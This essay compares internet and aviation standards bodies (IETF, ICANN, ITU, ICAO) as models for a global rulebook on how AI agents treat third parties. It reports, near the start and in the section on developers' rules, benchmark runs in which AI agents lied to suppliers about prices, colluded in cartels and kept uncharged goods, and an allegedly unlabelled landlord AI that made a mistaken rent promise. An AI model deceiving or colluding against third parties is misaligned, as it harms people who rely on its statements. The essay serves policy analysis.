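# Internet and Aviation Standards Bodies as Models for a Global Rulebook for AI Agents

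## The question and the four bodies

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that takes actions to reach a goal someone set, such as sending messages, buying things, signing forms or running code. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal, and anyone else its actions affect is a third party. An agent that books a table or haggles over a price deals mostly with third parties, who never chose to use it, and the number of these third parties grows every month. *AI Agents Hit The Phones* (Loosemore, 2026) notes that in November 2026 Meta let its personal agent, Muse, phone American businesses for paying subscribers. By the end of that month, British restaurants were having trouble with automated reservation requests, according to *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (Business Quarter, 2026).

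An agent can harm a third party by serving its principal. Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by having them run small businesses, gives a model $500, a vending machine and one simulated year to make as much money as it can. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda. It told a competing supplier that the current one charged $1.00, a discount it had requested but been refused. The new supplier matched that price. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in front of the model or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. All three models in the test lied to suppliers by that standard. The suppliers were simulated, so nobody lost real money.

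Laura Mack, a tenant in Raleigh, North Carolina, lost a real home, though the facts of her case are less clear. She owed $3,934.17 in rent. *Woman Evicted After Landlord’s AI Assistant Allegedly Said She Could Delay $3,934* (DRMahfouz, 2026) reports that an email bearing the name of her apartment complex asked her on 8 November when she could pay, that a reply accepted 30 November, and that the complex evicted her on 19 November. *Landlord’s AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman* (Landymore, 2026), citing the local broadcaster WRAL, reports that a leasing agent allegedly told her afterwards that the complex's AI assistant, Olivia, had written the emails and granted the extension by mistake. Olivia's messages should normally be labelled as AI, but the ones Mack received were not. The complex has not publicly confirmed any of this, and Mack has gone to court. If her account is right, the promise was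 a mistake and not an attempt to cheat her, but the landlord was free to disown it and she lost her home because she had believed it.

A North Carolina court can settle Mack's dispute, but it can do little about an agent that runs on one country's model, acts for a principal in a second country and phones a business in a third. No organisation today writes a rulebook, meaning a common set of rules on what agents may do to others. The question is who could write one that binds all such cross-border agents, and by what process.

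### Where the rules come from now

The rules that do exist start with the developers, each of which writes down how it wants its model to behave and trains the model towards that description. How an agent treats third parties therefore depends on which company built the model, and even on the version. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six games it played against other models. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and never took part, but it still lied to suppliers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra never lied, while its much cheaper sibling GPT-6 Sol did, and also kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for. A supplier who receives an email from one of these agents cannot tell which of these behaviours to expect.

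Contracts add rules for the parties who sign them. *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the booking platform Resy has banned bots outright. Resy can do this because anyone who books through it accepts its terms. A restaurant that takes bookings by telephone has no such agreement with its callers.

National law applies even to people who have not signed any agreement, but courts are still working out how older statutes apply to agents. In August 2026 a US appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in its claim that agents from the AI company Perplexity had broken the federal computer-fraud statute by covertly accessing customers' accounts. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* points out that those agents were acting for human users. No court has yet decided how to establish intent when a program causes an intrusion.

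Laws on disclosure are patchy. Since 2019, California has banned the use of bots that conceal what they are in order to sell something or sway a vote, and the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI. In North Carolina, state senator Jim Burgin has tried for three years to pass a "Bot Bill" with a similar duty, but it has not advanced. Singapore published a governance framework for agents in January 2026. *Governance by Design* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, domestic framework that applies to agents operating across borders only if an organisation based in Singapore deploys them.

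### Names, formats and conduct

People who look for a global rule-writer tend to look first at the organisations that already run shared technical systems, and in doing so confuse identifiers, protocols and conduct. A telephone call involves all three. The number you dial is an identifier, and somebody has to make sure that no two subscribers have the same one. The signals that set up the call follow a protocol, which *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) defines as a standardised set of rules for the format and exchange of data between systems. Whether the caller may pretend to be your bank is a question of conduct, and the phone network can work perfectly even when the caller lies.

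Agents already have protocols, most of them built by companies. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives agents a standard way to use outside tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) gives them a standard way to exchange messages. Other projects work on how agents find one another and prove their identity. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) treats these as layers of a stack, which different groups standardise separately because each solves a different problem. Complying with every layer would not prevent an agent from making up a price for a soda.

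The boundaries are not strict. A rule that agents must identify themselves is a rule of conduct, but it works better with a reliable register of names and a standard format for giving them. So a body that deals only in identifiers or protocols might still contribute, but its success with names or formats would not show that it could also govern behaviour.

### The four bodies

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops protocols. It grew out of the researchers who built the internet's military-funded predecessor and took its present form in January 1986. It has no formal membership. Anyone can take part as an individual, and governments have no reserved seats. Its documents include the specifications that let computers exchange data and web pages, along with a few texts on ethics. It decides by rough consensus, which means that participants have considered and answered every serious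 objection, even if some people still disagree. It produces voluntary standards, which are published specifications that no one is legally required to follow.

ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, coordinates the internet's identifiers. It decides which top-level domains (.com, .org and so on) exist and who runs them, and it coordinates the numerical addresses that domain names point to. It was founded in 1998 as a California non-profit under a plan from the US government, which kept a supervisory role until 2016. It has no member states either; domain name companies, other businesses, engineers and civil society groups work on its policies, and governments advise. Unlike the IETF, ICANN can make binding rules, but only for those who have signed contracts with it. Domain name companies must follow its rules known as consensus policies because their contracts require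 it. ICANN's bylaws forbid it to regulate content.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is by far the oldest of the four. Twenty European states founded it in Paris in 1865 to connect their telegraph networks, and it is now a United Nations agency with more than 190 member states. Companies and universities can join its technical work. The ITU handles both identifiers and protocols. It allocates radio frequencies and satellite orbits, manages telephone country codes and publishes technical standards for networks. Its Radio Regulations are a treaty and bind states, while its technical standards, called Recommendations, are voluntary unless a state writes them into its own law. Bucknall and colleagues note that the ITU has started to develop standards for AI agents.

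The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), also a UN agency with more than 190 member states, is the only one of the four bodies whose central work includes regulating conduct. It was created by the Chicago Convention, a treaty of December 1944, and has operated since 1947. It sets some technical standards, but also rules for how pilots and air traffic controllers must act. For example, two aircraft that meet head-on must each turn right. These rules are part of its Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs), which are annexed to the Convention. A state must apply the standards or file a difference, a formal notice to ICAO that its own rules depart from them. ICAO has no direct authority over pilots or airlines, so its rules apply to them through each state's law.

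### Who decides

The usual way to sort these bodies is by who makes the decisions. In a multistakeholder body, companies, engineers, civil society and governments make the rules together. States create intergovernmental bodies, such as the ITU and ICAO, by treaty and hold the votes in them. Analysys Mason's *The internet is governed by no one and everyone* follows common usage in presenting the IETF and ICANN as multistakeholder bodies.

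By the account of Milton Mueller, a Georgia Institute of Technology professor who has taken part in these arguments since the 1990s, the founders were building private self-government, and the label "multistakeholder" gets the history wrong. In a keynote speech published by the Internet Governance Project (2024), which he runs, he said that nobody used the word when the IETF and ICANN took shape. The word people used about ICANN was "privatization", and IETF participants spoke for themselves, not for stakeholder groups. ICANN followed from a 1997 Clinton administration policy paper, and Mueller told Hendrix (2025), in *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us*, that its purpose was to keep the internet away from national regulators and intergovernmental institutions like the ITU, in a space governed by private contracts.

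The word "multistakeholder" came later, from the United Nations, whose summits had used it since the 1990s for the practice of including civil society. At the World Summit on the Information Society, between 2002 and 2005, governments challenged ICANN's right to make public policy, and the internet community adopted the word because it needed to describe itself in terms diplomats could accept. Mueller thinks this did damage, because the promise that everyone could participate hid the real break with state authority.

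Mueller openly argues that non-state bodies should govern themselves, but his test for any organisation that calls itself multistakeholder is useful whatever one's politics. He asks who decides, and how. The definition of internet governance from the 2005 summit process has governments, business and civil society acting "in their respective roles", and Mueller reads that phrase as giving states the senior role. At NETmundial, a 2014 conference in São Paulo, the three groups queued in separate lines for the microphone and took turns speaking. Inside ICANN, governments are advisers to a private corporation. People call all three arrangements multistakeholder, but governments have a different say in decisions in each.

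### One rule, four questions

Following one small rule through each of the four bodies is enough to compare them. This rule, the disclosure rule, requires an agent, when asked, to say that it is an AI agent and to name a person or company answerable for it.

Dave Strauss, who co-owns the London restaurant Bouchon Racine, took a call from a voice that seemed slightly off and asked whether it was a bot. "Yes this is an AI booking process," it replied, in Faisal's account. That answer satisfies the first part of the rule but leaves out who was answerable. A call to a recruiter in South Korea came closer to meeting the whole rule. According to an anonymous forum post reported by Kim (2026) in the Korean article *Something Not Human Phoned the Company*, the caller announced at once that it was an applicant's AI assistant, then asked whether the interview could be rescheduled.

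Neither agent helped its principal much by being honest. Strauss told the bot never to call again, and the recruiter thought less of the applicant. These are two anecdotes, one of them unverifiable, but they suggest that following even this very mild rule can hurt a principal, who might prefer an agent that dodges the question. The rule also has gaps. It would not have stopped the lie about the soda, and it might not have helped Mack, who had no reason to ask because she thought someone in the office had written the emails, which mentioned the hole in her bathroom ceiling. The disclosure rule is a useful test because it is so mild, and a body that could not get agents to follow it probably couldn't enforce anything stricter.

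Four questions apply to every model. The first is who drafts the rule. The drafter has to decide whether "are you real?" counts as asking, and whether a shell company counts as answerable. The second is who adopts the rule, which includes whose agreement turns the draft into a rule and whether one government or one large developer can block it.

The third question is who enforces the rules. A rule of conduct needs someone to notice a breach and someone able to act on it. Enforcement often depends on a control point, a place in a system whose operator can refuse service to those who break the rules. ICANN has one in the root zone, the master list of top-level domains. Mueller doubts that AI has any equivalent, and he told his audience in 2024 that he laughs when he hears calls for global governance of AI. States can also override both private and intergovernmental bodies, which means that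 a state's law, pressure or refusal sets aside a body's rule or decision.

The last issue is who amends the rule. The wording above assumes that a person asks and an agent answers. Once the restaurant has its own agent answering the phone, one agent will ask and another will answer. Someone will need the authority to rewrite the rule for that case before most bookings work that way.

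## The case for open engineering consensus: the IETF

For forty years the IETF has got rival companies to agree on how their machines exchange data, and some of the people who built the internet now want an "IETF for AI". Google's Vinton Cerf, who co-designed the internet's core protocols, TCP/IP, and Ericsson's Mallik Tatipamula call for one in *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?*, a post for Communications of the ACM. They argue that the world trusted and adopted TCP/IP because no company or government owned it, whereas a handful of large companies control AI.

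If a rulebook for AI agents were written the way the IETF writes standards, a restaurant owner tired of robot callers could join the drafting mailing list for free, without being nominated. If she pointed out a flaw, the group would have to answer it, even if a large developer had sent twenty engineers who disagreed with her. People would write software to the draft while the text could still change, so they would find out early whether it worked. A developer that lost an argument would at least have heard the reasons and could see that no competitor had dictated the result, which matters when standards are voluntary. *Agentic AI communications* (2026), an opinion post on the IETF's site, adds that a standard many vendors work out together usually reaches further than one vendor's design.

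Cerf and Tatipamula want their new body to work mainly on protocols between agents, along with registries of agent and model identifiers. They do not propose that it write rules of conduct, such as bans on lying or price-fixing.

### How a standard is made

New work usually starts with an exploratory session called a BoF, short for "birds of a feather". The Internet Society's *Birds of a Feather (BoFs)* explains that people hold these sessions to find out whether an issue is clear enough, and interests enough people, to justify a working group. The organisers have to apply first. The request for a 2026 session on agents, Krishnan's *Agent Communication Protocols* (2026), had to list existing protocols, the changes they would need and anything that would have to be entirely new.

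If the idea survives, its supporters draft a charter, which sets out what the working group will produce and what it must not take on. The Internet Engineering Steering Group, made up mostly of the directors of the IETF's technical areas, publishes the draft for comment and then decides whether to approve it. For example, the IETF's *WG Review* (2026) invited comments until 23 February on a charter for a group on "Authenticated Transfer". The charter limits later debates, because the chairs can stop any discussion outside it.

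Anyone can submit a draft standard. It has no official standing and expires after six months unless someone updates it. The working group picks a draft to build on, and the editors revise it as people raise problems on the mailing list and at the IETF's three meetings a year.

The chairs of a working group decide when it has reached rough consensus. They do not count votes, although they often gauge opinion by asking people in the room to hum for or against a proposal. The IETF's rules for working groups set no exact threshold, though under them 51 per cent is not enough and 99 per cent is more than enough. Pete Resnick, a former area director, explained the idea in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014) because he worried that working groups were slipping into majority voting. The document is RFC 7282, one of the numbered Requests for Comments in which the IETF publishes its standards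 and other documents. In it, he argued that chairs should ask what is wrong with a proposal and worry less about how many people like it.

Suppose that a hundred participants support a version of the disclosure rule that requires an agent to name the person it acts for. Five object that a woman hiding from a violent ex-husband could not then safely have an agent phone landlords about flats. If the hundred have no answer, the chairs cannot declare rough consensus, despite the majority. The group might answer by letting the agent name the company that runs it instead. The chairs could then go ahead even if the five were still unhappy, because the group would have answered their objection. By the same logic, Resnick argued, five supporters can still have rough consensus if a hundred people turn up to say no but raise nothing that the group hasn't already answered.

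Requiring a working group to answer objections would help a restaurant owner outnumbered by twenty engineers. But the requirement works best when people can settle an objection by testing or calculation. A developer might object to a rule requiring agents to be honest with third parties, on the grounds that honest agents get worse deals for their principals. Whether that is a reason to drop the rule depends on how much the principal's interests should count against the third party's, which no prototype can settle. The chairs would have to judge whether the group had answered an objection that rests on a disagreement about values.

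When the working group has finished, the steering group issues a "last call", giving the whole IETF at least two weeks to comment. The steering group's members then vote on the document, and any one area director can hold it up by entering a "Discuss", an objection that the authors must resolve. Anyone who thinks a working group went wrong can appeal to its chairs, then to the area director, then to the full steering group and finally to the Internet Architecture Board, the IETF's senior technical committee. A complaint that the procedures themselves are unfair can go on to the trustees of the Internet Society, the non-profit that supports the IETF.

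David Clark, one of the internet's early architects, summed up the IETF's culture in 1992, "We reject: kings, presidents and voting. We believe in: rough consensus and running code." But a document can usually become a Proposed Standard, the first of two levels, without working software, though reviewers like to see some. Only the higher level, Internet Standard, requires at least two independent implementations that work together, and most documents never reach it.

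IETF standards use a few capitalised words, defined in Scott Bradner's RFC 2119 (1997), to show how strict each rule is. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks something that an implementer may skip for a good reason, after weighing the consequences. A standard for AI agents might say that an agent MUST reply when someone asks whether it is an AI, and SHOULD reply within two seconds. Bradner told authors to use these words sparingly, only where they are needed for systems to work together or to limit behaviour that could cause harm. His example of harm was a computer that resends data too often, so IETF standards already contain some rules on how one machine may treat others. But following a standard is voluntary, and a MUST applies only to those who claim to follow it.

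### Leaders chosen by lottery

Working group chairs and area directors have a lot of discretion in this process, so it matters who appoints them. Area directors appoint the chairs. A Nominating Committee picks the area directors, and the IETF draws that committee's ten voting members at random each year from volunteers who qualify by, for example, attending three of the last five meetings. The draw uses public numbers such as lottery results so that anyone can repeat the calculation. No more than two of the ten may have the same employer.

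Participants can also remove their leaders. According to Bucknall and colleagues, twenty people who qualify for the Nominating Committee can trigger a recall committee by petition, and that committee can dismiss a leader by a three-quarters majority. Because the members of both committees are chosen at random, a company that wanted to capture the IETF's leadership would not know in advance whom to lobby. By contrast, the two lead maintainers of MCP, the most widely used agent protocol, hold their positions for life.

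### How TCP/IP beat OSI

Supporters of the IETF's methods point to TCP/IP's victory over Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a competing set of network protocols that had government support. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the committee that is now the ITU's standards arm developed OSI in the 1980s. The European Community, national telephone administrations and major vendors such as IBM backed it.

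Bucknall and colleagues trace OSI's failure to how it was developed. Delegations from national standards bodies negotiated complete specifications before anyone had built the software. Reconciling their many competing interests made the specifications very complex, and companies struggled to make products that worked together. The developers of TCP/IP tested and deployed code as they designed the protocols. By the early 1990s, many of the ISO committees working on OSI were coordinating their work by email over TCP/IP. The web's rapid growth after 1993 made TCP/IP impossible to displace, and American and European mandates for OSI faded. A few pieces of OSI survived, notably the X.509 certificates that help secure websites today.

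This history is weaker evidence for open consensus than it looks. The US Department of Defense paid for TCP/IP and made it the only protocol on its research network on 1 January 1983, three years before the IETF existed. Universities were using it widely while OSI's committees were still negotiating. Testing made TCP/IP better, but public money, a compulsory switch and a head start also helped it win. The disclosure rule also lacks an incentive that TCP/IP had as a shared format, because a university that adopted TCP/IP could reach everyone else who used it, and a principal gains nothing similar by following the rule.

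### Two positions on policy

The IETF has occasionally taken a position on a political question. In 1999, as telephone calls were starting to move onto the internet, its participants argued over whether to build wiretapping features into their protocols. Laws in the United States and elsewhere required phone companies to let the police listen in. *IETF Policy on Wiretapping* (RFC 2804, 2000), issued by the Internet Architecture Board and the steering group, stated that the IETF would not consider requirements for wiretapping when it designed standards. It argued that an international body was the wrong place to satisfy laws that differ between countries, and that the extra features would make protocols more complex and therefore less secure.

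The IETF declined to take a moral position on wiretapping because its participants did not agree on one and because, it wrote, nobody can detect the morality of an act "on the wire". It asked anyone who built wiretapping features to describe them openly. In 2004, Cisco engineers published their company's design as an RFC, for information only.

The second case followed Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency and its partners. RFC 7258, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (2014), by Stephen Farrell and Hannes Tschofenig, set out the IETF's response. It uses "attack" in a technical sense that covers any spy agency, company or criminal that collects data on this scale, whatever the motive. Under the RFC, IETF protocol designers should make such monitoring harder where they can, and must be ready to explain how they have considered it.

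So rough consensus can produce firm decisions that powerful governments dislike. But both decisions covered only what the IETF's own participants would design. Farrell and Tschofenig could not make the NSA stop monitoring, and the police could still get wiretaps from companies. An equivalent policy for agents might be that no IETF protocol should help an agent pass as human. That would be worth having, but a developer could still train its agent to lie.

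### The Vienna session on agents

AI agents reached the IETF's agenda in Montreal in November 2025, when about 125 people attended an informal side meeting and roughly as many joined online. RIPE Labs' *Birds of a Feather at IETF 126 Vienna* described a rush of competing, overlapping protocols by the following summer. Engineers from companies including Cisco, Huawei, Nokia, Alibaba and China Mobile proposed a working group called agentproto to define how agents from different companies start, maintain and end a shared session, and to write a "framework" showing how the protocols fit together. The IETF's attendance list for the exploratory session in Vienna on 23 July 2026 has 368 names.

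At the end, the chairs asked for non-binding shows of hands. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), still in draft, record the results.

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
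| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a group form, with a charter based on this draft? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Respondents favoured a group by 154 to 51 but rejected the proposed scope by 124 to 38. The draft charter, reproduced in the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026), explicitly excluded conduct from that scope. It ruled out any standardisation of "agent behavior, decision-making, or planning semantics". It also ruled out "AI agent behavioral security", such as preventing a model from making things up, though a protocol could still prompt a user to confirm an action.

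Altanai Bisht was the only speaker on record who objected to the second exclusion, behavioural security. She did not expect the group to solve deepfakes, but wanted the protocol to carry signals that would help applications detect misuse such as fake calls. The minutes suggest that the vote on scope was not support for her position, because several speakers wanted the group to do less. Brian Trammell asked for the minimum set of new components, Farrell suggested dropping the framework, and others complained that the charter did not define an agent clearly.

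Two other participants asked questions related to the part of the disclosure rule about naming someone answerable. Thomas Hardjono asked whether the framework would cover ownership, so that people could assign legal liability, and mentioned that the American Bar Association was interested. Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out that sessions end and credentials expire, so an audit is only useful if someone can still identify who was responsible for the agent. He asked whether the group would treat the lack of a "durable owner" as a gap or assume somebody else was dealing with it. The minutes record no answer to either question.

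The last row of the table shows that more than three times as many people offered to write or review drafts as to implement the protocols, which should worry anyone who believes in running code. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the MCP and A2A communities would rebuild their protocols on a new IETF standard when those protocols already handle sessions at scale. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 170,000 tools that agents can already use through MCP. This time the IETF risks ending up where OSI did, with a committee specifying something that its users already have. The proposers know this and say they want to supply parts that MCP and A2A can use. They took one MCP developer's suggested changes to the charter as a sign of willingness to cooperate.

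After Vienna the charter went back for revision on a new mailing list. Responsibility got its own session at the next meeting, IETF 127, held in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November 2026. Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson and two colleagues had proposed it in May. Kühlewind (2026) described the aim in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* as a common way to record who initiated an agent's action, under what authority, and how its permissions changed along the way. A draft charter she circulated, preserved by The Mail Archive, proposed extending existing web protocols to carry this information.

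AUDIT was another exploratory session, and the chairs' agenda, published by the IETF, allowed no presentations of solutions. It listed agentproto as related work, without indicating whether the steering group had approved a charter for it. Kühlewind's stated purposes are compliance, debugging and user trust. A tenant in Laura Mack's position would benefit only if she or a court could obtain the records.

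### The disclosure rule at the IETF

Supporters of the disclosure rule would first need a working group whose charter allowed it, which Agentproto's draft charter did not. The technical part would then be fairly easy. The group's engineers could define a message for asking "are you an AI agent?" and a reply with one field for the answer and another for the name of whoever is responsible for the agent. They could also require a digital signature, so that a restaurant's booking software could check that the named company had issued the reply.

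The signature would prove who made the statement, but not that it was true. A developer could set up a shell company to sign its agents' replies, or send a false "no" in the correct format. The standard could require that the answer MUST be truthful, and a lying agent would then breach it. But the restaurant could not tell from the message that the agent had lied, and the IETF has no inspectors and no penalties. The IETF already accepts this limit in its work on a format for website owners to state how AI companies may use their content. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) points out that the working group does not try to enforce those preferences or to find out whether an AI system has respected them.

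The rule would also have to work when a person picks up the phone. Dave Strauss and the booking bot spoke ordinary English and used no protocol. A phone network could carry a signal that marks the caller as an agent, but only if the agent's operator chose to send it.

No government or company has a formal veto over the text, but a single area director could delay it, and a developer that disliked the result could choose not to use it. Amending the rule to cover a restaurant's agent taking a call from a customer's agent would require a new draft and a repeat of the same steps. The IETF would be in a better position here than with Strauss's call, because both sides would be running software that could exchange the message, and the restaurant's agent could hang up on any caller that didn't send one.

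## The case for a private body that binds by contract: ICANN

A restaurant could hang up on an agent that ignored an IETF standard, but the IETF could do nothing to the agent's developer. ICANN can punish companies that break its rules, because companies need its permission to run or sell domain names under endings such as .com, and they must sign a contract containing the rules to get that permission.

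ICANN's contracts apply across borders. Suppose a seller in Arizona sells someone in Vietnam a domain name that imitates a Brazilian bank's. The bank can file a complaint online instead of suing in any of the three countries. If it wins, the seller's contract with ICANN requires the seller to transfer the name, even though no parliament ratified that rule. A treaty on AI agents could take many years to negotiate and would bind only the states that joined it, whereas contracts with the companies that agents depend on could apply wherever those companies do business.

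### From the root zone to the domain holder

When you visit example.com, your internet provider's software first gets the location of the computers responsible for .com from a root server, then gets the location of example.com from those computers. The root servers all hold copies of ICANN's master list, the root zone. If .com disappeared from that list, .com addresses would soon stop working almost everywhere.

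A company that runs a top-level domain is a registry. Verisign, the registry for .com, keeps the database of every name that ends in .com. The public buys names from registrars, which are retailers such as GoDaddy, and the buyer becomes the domain holder. ICANN has contracts with registries and registrars but not with domain holders. It does, however, require registrars to include certain terms in their customer agreements.

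Since April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required a registrar to act promptly once it has good evidence that a customer is using a domain name for phishing. Usually the registrar suspends the name, so a customer who may never have heard of ICANN loses it. If the registrar does nothing, ICANN can withdraw the registrar's accreditation, and the registrar can then no longer sell .com names or any others that ICANN's contracts cover.

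ICANN's participants disagree about how much further such duties should go. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, reported that some participants at ICANN's October 2025 meeting in Dublin thought its definition of abuse was too narrow, because it leaves out judgments about content and so misses much of what scammers do. Others feared that wider powers would invite censorship and draw a technical body into politics.

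The chain of contracts also leaves out country domains such as .uk and .de. The organisations that run them answer mainly to their own governments and local users, and ICANN's consensus policies do not bind them.

### How a consensus policy becomes binding

Registries and registrars sign contracts that commit them to follow policies ICANN has not yet written. One policy added this way requires registrars to warn customers about a month before a domain name expires, and again about a week before. Its history shows how ICANN adds a new rule to contracts that companies have already signed.

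The process starts with an issue report, in which ICANN's staff describe a problem and advise whether it falls within ICANN's remit. The board, an advisory committee or the council of the Generic Names Supporting Organization (the "names council" from here on) can request one. The names council manages policy for top-level domains other than country domains. In 2008 the advisory committee that represents ordinary internet users requested a report because people were losing domain names they had forgotten to renew.

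The names council then votes on whether to open a policy process. It has two houses, one for registries and registrars and one for commercial and non-commercial users of domain names. If the issue is within ICANN's remit, votes from just over a third of each house are enough to open the process. The council opened the process on expired names in 2009, and a working group drafted recommendations, published them for public comment and revised them.

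The finished recommendations become binding only if a supermajority of the names council approves them, which takes two-thirds of each house, or three-quarters of one house and a majority of the other. Registries and registrars hold six of the seven votes in their house, so together they can block any rule. A similar body for AI agents would probably have to give developers a comparable block of votes to persuade them to sign.

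Next the policy goes to ICANN's board, which has 16 voting directors. The board must adopt a policy that has a supermajority unless at least 11 directors (more than two-thirds) decide that it would harm the interests of ICANN or its community. If they do, the board must send the policy back to the names council with its reasons. The board approved the policy on expired names in 2011.

Registrars had to comply from August 2013 whether or not they had supported the policy, and nobody had to renegotiate a contract. ICANN had taken almost five years to introduce a minor requirement to send reminder emails.

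Companies accept this arrangement partly because the contracts list the subjects that a consensus policy may cover. These subjects include the security and stability of the domain name system, records of who holds each name, and disputes over names. ICANN cannot use a consensus policy to set the prices that registries charge. A contract for AI developers would also need a list, and its wording would be contentious. "Honest dealing with third parties" would cover the lie about the soda, but a developer that agreed to it would let others decide how its product may bargain.

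### Governments as advisers

Governments take part through the Governmental Advisory Committee, which has more than 180 members. It can advise the board on any ICANN matter that touches public policy. If no member formally objects to a piece of advice, it counts as consensus advice, and the board can reject it only with the votes of at least 60 per cent of directors, or 10 of the 16. The board must then look for a solution that both sides can accept. If they can't find one, the board can go ahead but must explain why.

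Governments' advice to ICANN's board loses its special weight if even one government objects to it, and governments cannot give the board orders even when they all agree. They can still put considerable pressure on it, as later disputes over .xxx and .amazon showed.

A multistakeholder body for AI agents could copy these voting rules fairly easily, but it would find it harder to persuade governments to accept them. States already regulate fraud, consumer contracts and employment, and many would see rules for agents as part of that work. By contrast, few governments had any policy on domain names when ICANN began.

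### What replaced American oversight

The US government had a stronger position than other governments. From 1998, ICANN worked under a contract with the US Commerce Department, which had to approve changes to the root zone and could in principle have given the job to someone else. The contract lapsed on 1 October 2016.

Governments often delegate work to expert bodies, but they usually keep the power to take it back. In *Multistakeholder Regulation and the Future of the Internet*, the legal scholar Kal Raustiala (2023) asks why a government would permanently give up control of something as valuable as the internet's naming system. He argues that the Obama administration wanted to keep the system away from bodies such as the ITU, the same motive Mueller sees in ICANN's founding. Other governments, many of them authoritarian, were pressing for more control.

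ICANN never needed a treaty, but it still relied on a state. It got the root zone, the list of top-level domains, from a government that already controlled it. No government has a similar list of AI agents to hand over.

ICANN rewrote its bylaws to replace American oversight. Its *Glossary* for the current round of applications lists the four ways to challenge ICANN's actions: the Empowered Community, reconsideration, the Independent Review Process and the Ombudsman. Reconsideration is a request for the board to look at a decision again, and the Ombudsman handles complaints of unfair treatment. The Empowered Community and the Independent Review Process have more force.

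The Empowered Community consists of five groups: the names organisation, the managers of country domains, the regional bodies that hand out internet addresses, the users' committee and the governments' committee. Together they can reject ICANN's budget, block changes to its bylaws and remove directors. Dismissing the whole board requires the support of four of the five groups.

Anyone harmed by an ICANN decision can seek independent review if the decision may have broken the bylaws. Outside arbitrators hear the case and their ruling binds ICANN, but they cannot overturn a decision just because it was unwise. Nine years after the American contract ended, participants in Dublin questioned whether these mechanisms represent them adequately, according to the Stimson Center.

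### The domain name dispute policy

The Brazilian bank would rely on the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP), which ICANN adopted in 1999 to deal with people who registered others' trademarks as domain names. It is ICANN's main success in governing conduct. Registrars must include it in every customer agreement, so each domain holder has accepted the procedure before any dispute begins.

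The complainant must prove that the domain name is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in the name, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. One or three panellists decide from written submissions, usually within a couple of months. They can cancel or transfer the name but cannot award damages. The registrar carries out the decision after ten business days unless the holder has gone to court.

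In October 1999 Michael Bosman, a California resident, registered worldwrestlingfederation.com and three days later offered to sell it to the wrestling company for $1,000. A panellist ordered him to transfer it the following January, in the first case decided under the policy. The World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency that handles the most disputes of this kind, received over 6,000 complaints in both 2023 and 2024, including some under similar policies for country domains. Trademark owners win the great majority of decided cases, and many domain holders never reply.

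Most national legal systems would struggle to settle that many cross-border disputes so quickly. But the UDRP had advantages that a rulebook for AI agents would lack. Most countries already protected trademarks, so ICANN did not have to invent the underlying rule. A trademark owner can see the offending name and usually has the money and motive to complain. Someone deceived by an AI agent on the telephone may never find out it was an agent. Even if she does, and wins her case, there may be no equivalent of a registrar to enforce the decision against the agent.

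### A registry for AI agents

In *Know your .agent!* (2026), Esther Dyson, ICANN's founding chair, proposes to get round that last problem by giving agents domain names. She doesn't think ICANN itself would be a good AI regulator, because it is "pretty laissez-faire" and lets the registries decide most questions about who holds a name and what they do with it. But a registry can be stricter. The .edu registry accepts only educational institutions, and she wants a new .agent registry to accept only operators who agree to rules on transparency and liability.

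Dyson argues that nobody can jail an AI agent, so the way to hold it accountable is to tie it to people or organisations that have something to lose. She compares the registry to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which requires companies that sell shares to the public to be audited. She also wants every holder of a .agent name to carry liability insurance, reasoning that an insurer with its own money at risk will judge an agent more carefully than a marketing firm would. Dyson is not neutral, because she advises Agent Community, the group behind one of the applications for .agent, though she says she isn't doing it for money.

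Balázs Nemethi, who had worked on digital identity, founded Agent Community in January 2025. It is free to join and has nearly 30,000 members. *We Filed the .agent Application. Here Is What It Took* (Nemethi, 2026) recounts submitting the application for .agent on 12 August 2026, about forty minutes before ICANN closed its first application window since 2012. The formal applicant is Open Agent Registry, Inc. Its proposed policy would require someone identifiable to accept responsibility for the agents operating under each .agent name. It has offered to write its commitments into its contract with ICANN, which would allow ICANN to enforce them.

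Hugging Face and Replit, two companies whose tools many AI developers use, endorsed the plan. Dyson noted in May that OpenAI and the other big names had not. The applications ICANN published on 7 October included OpenAI's own bid for .agent. CircleID's *OpenAI, Meta and Registry Operators Seek New gTLDs* lists 13 applicants for .agent, including Meta and Google's Charleston Road Registry. CaptainDNS's *New gTLD 2026* (2026) reports that no other domain ending attracted as many.

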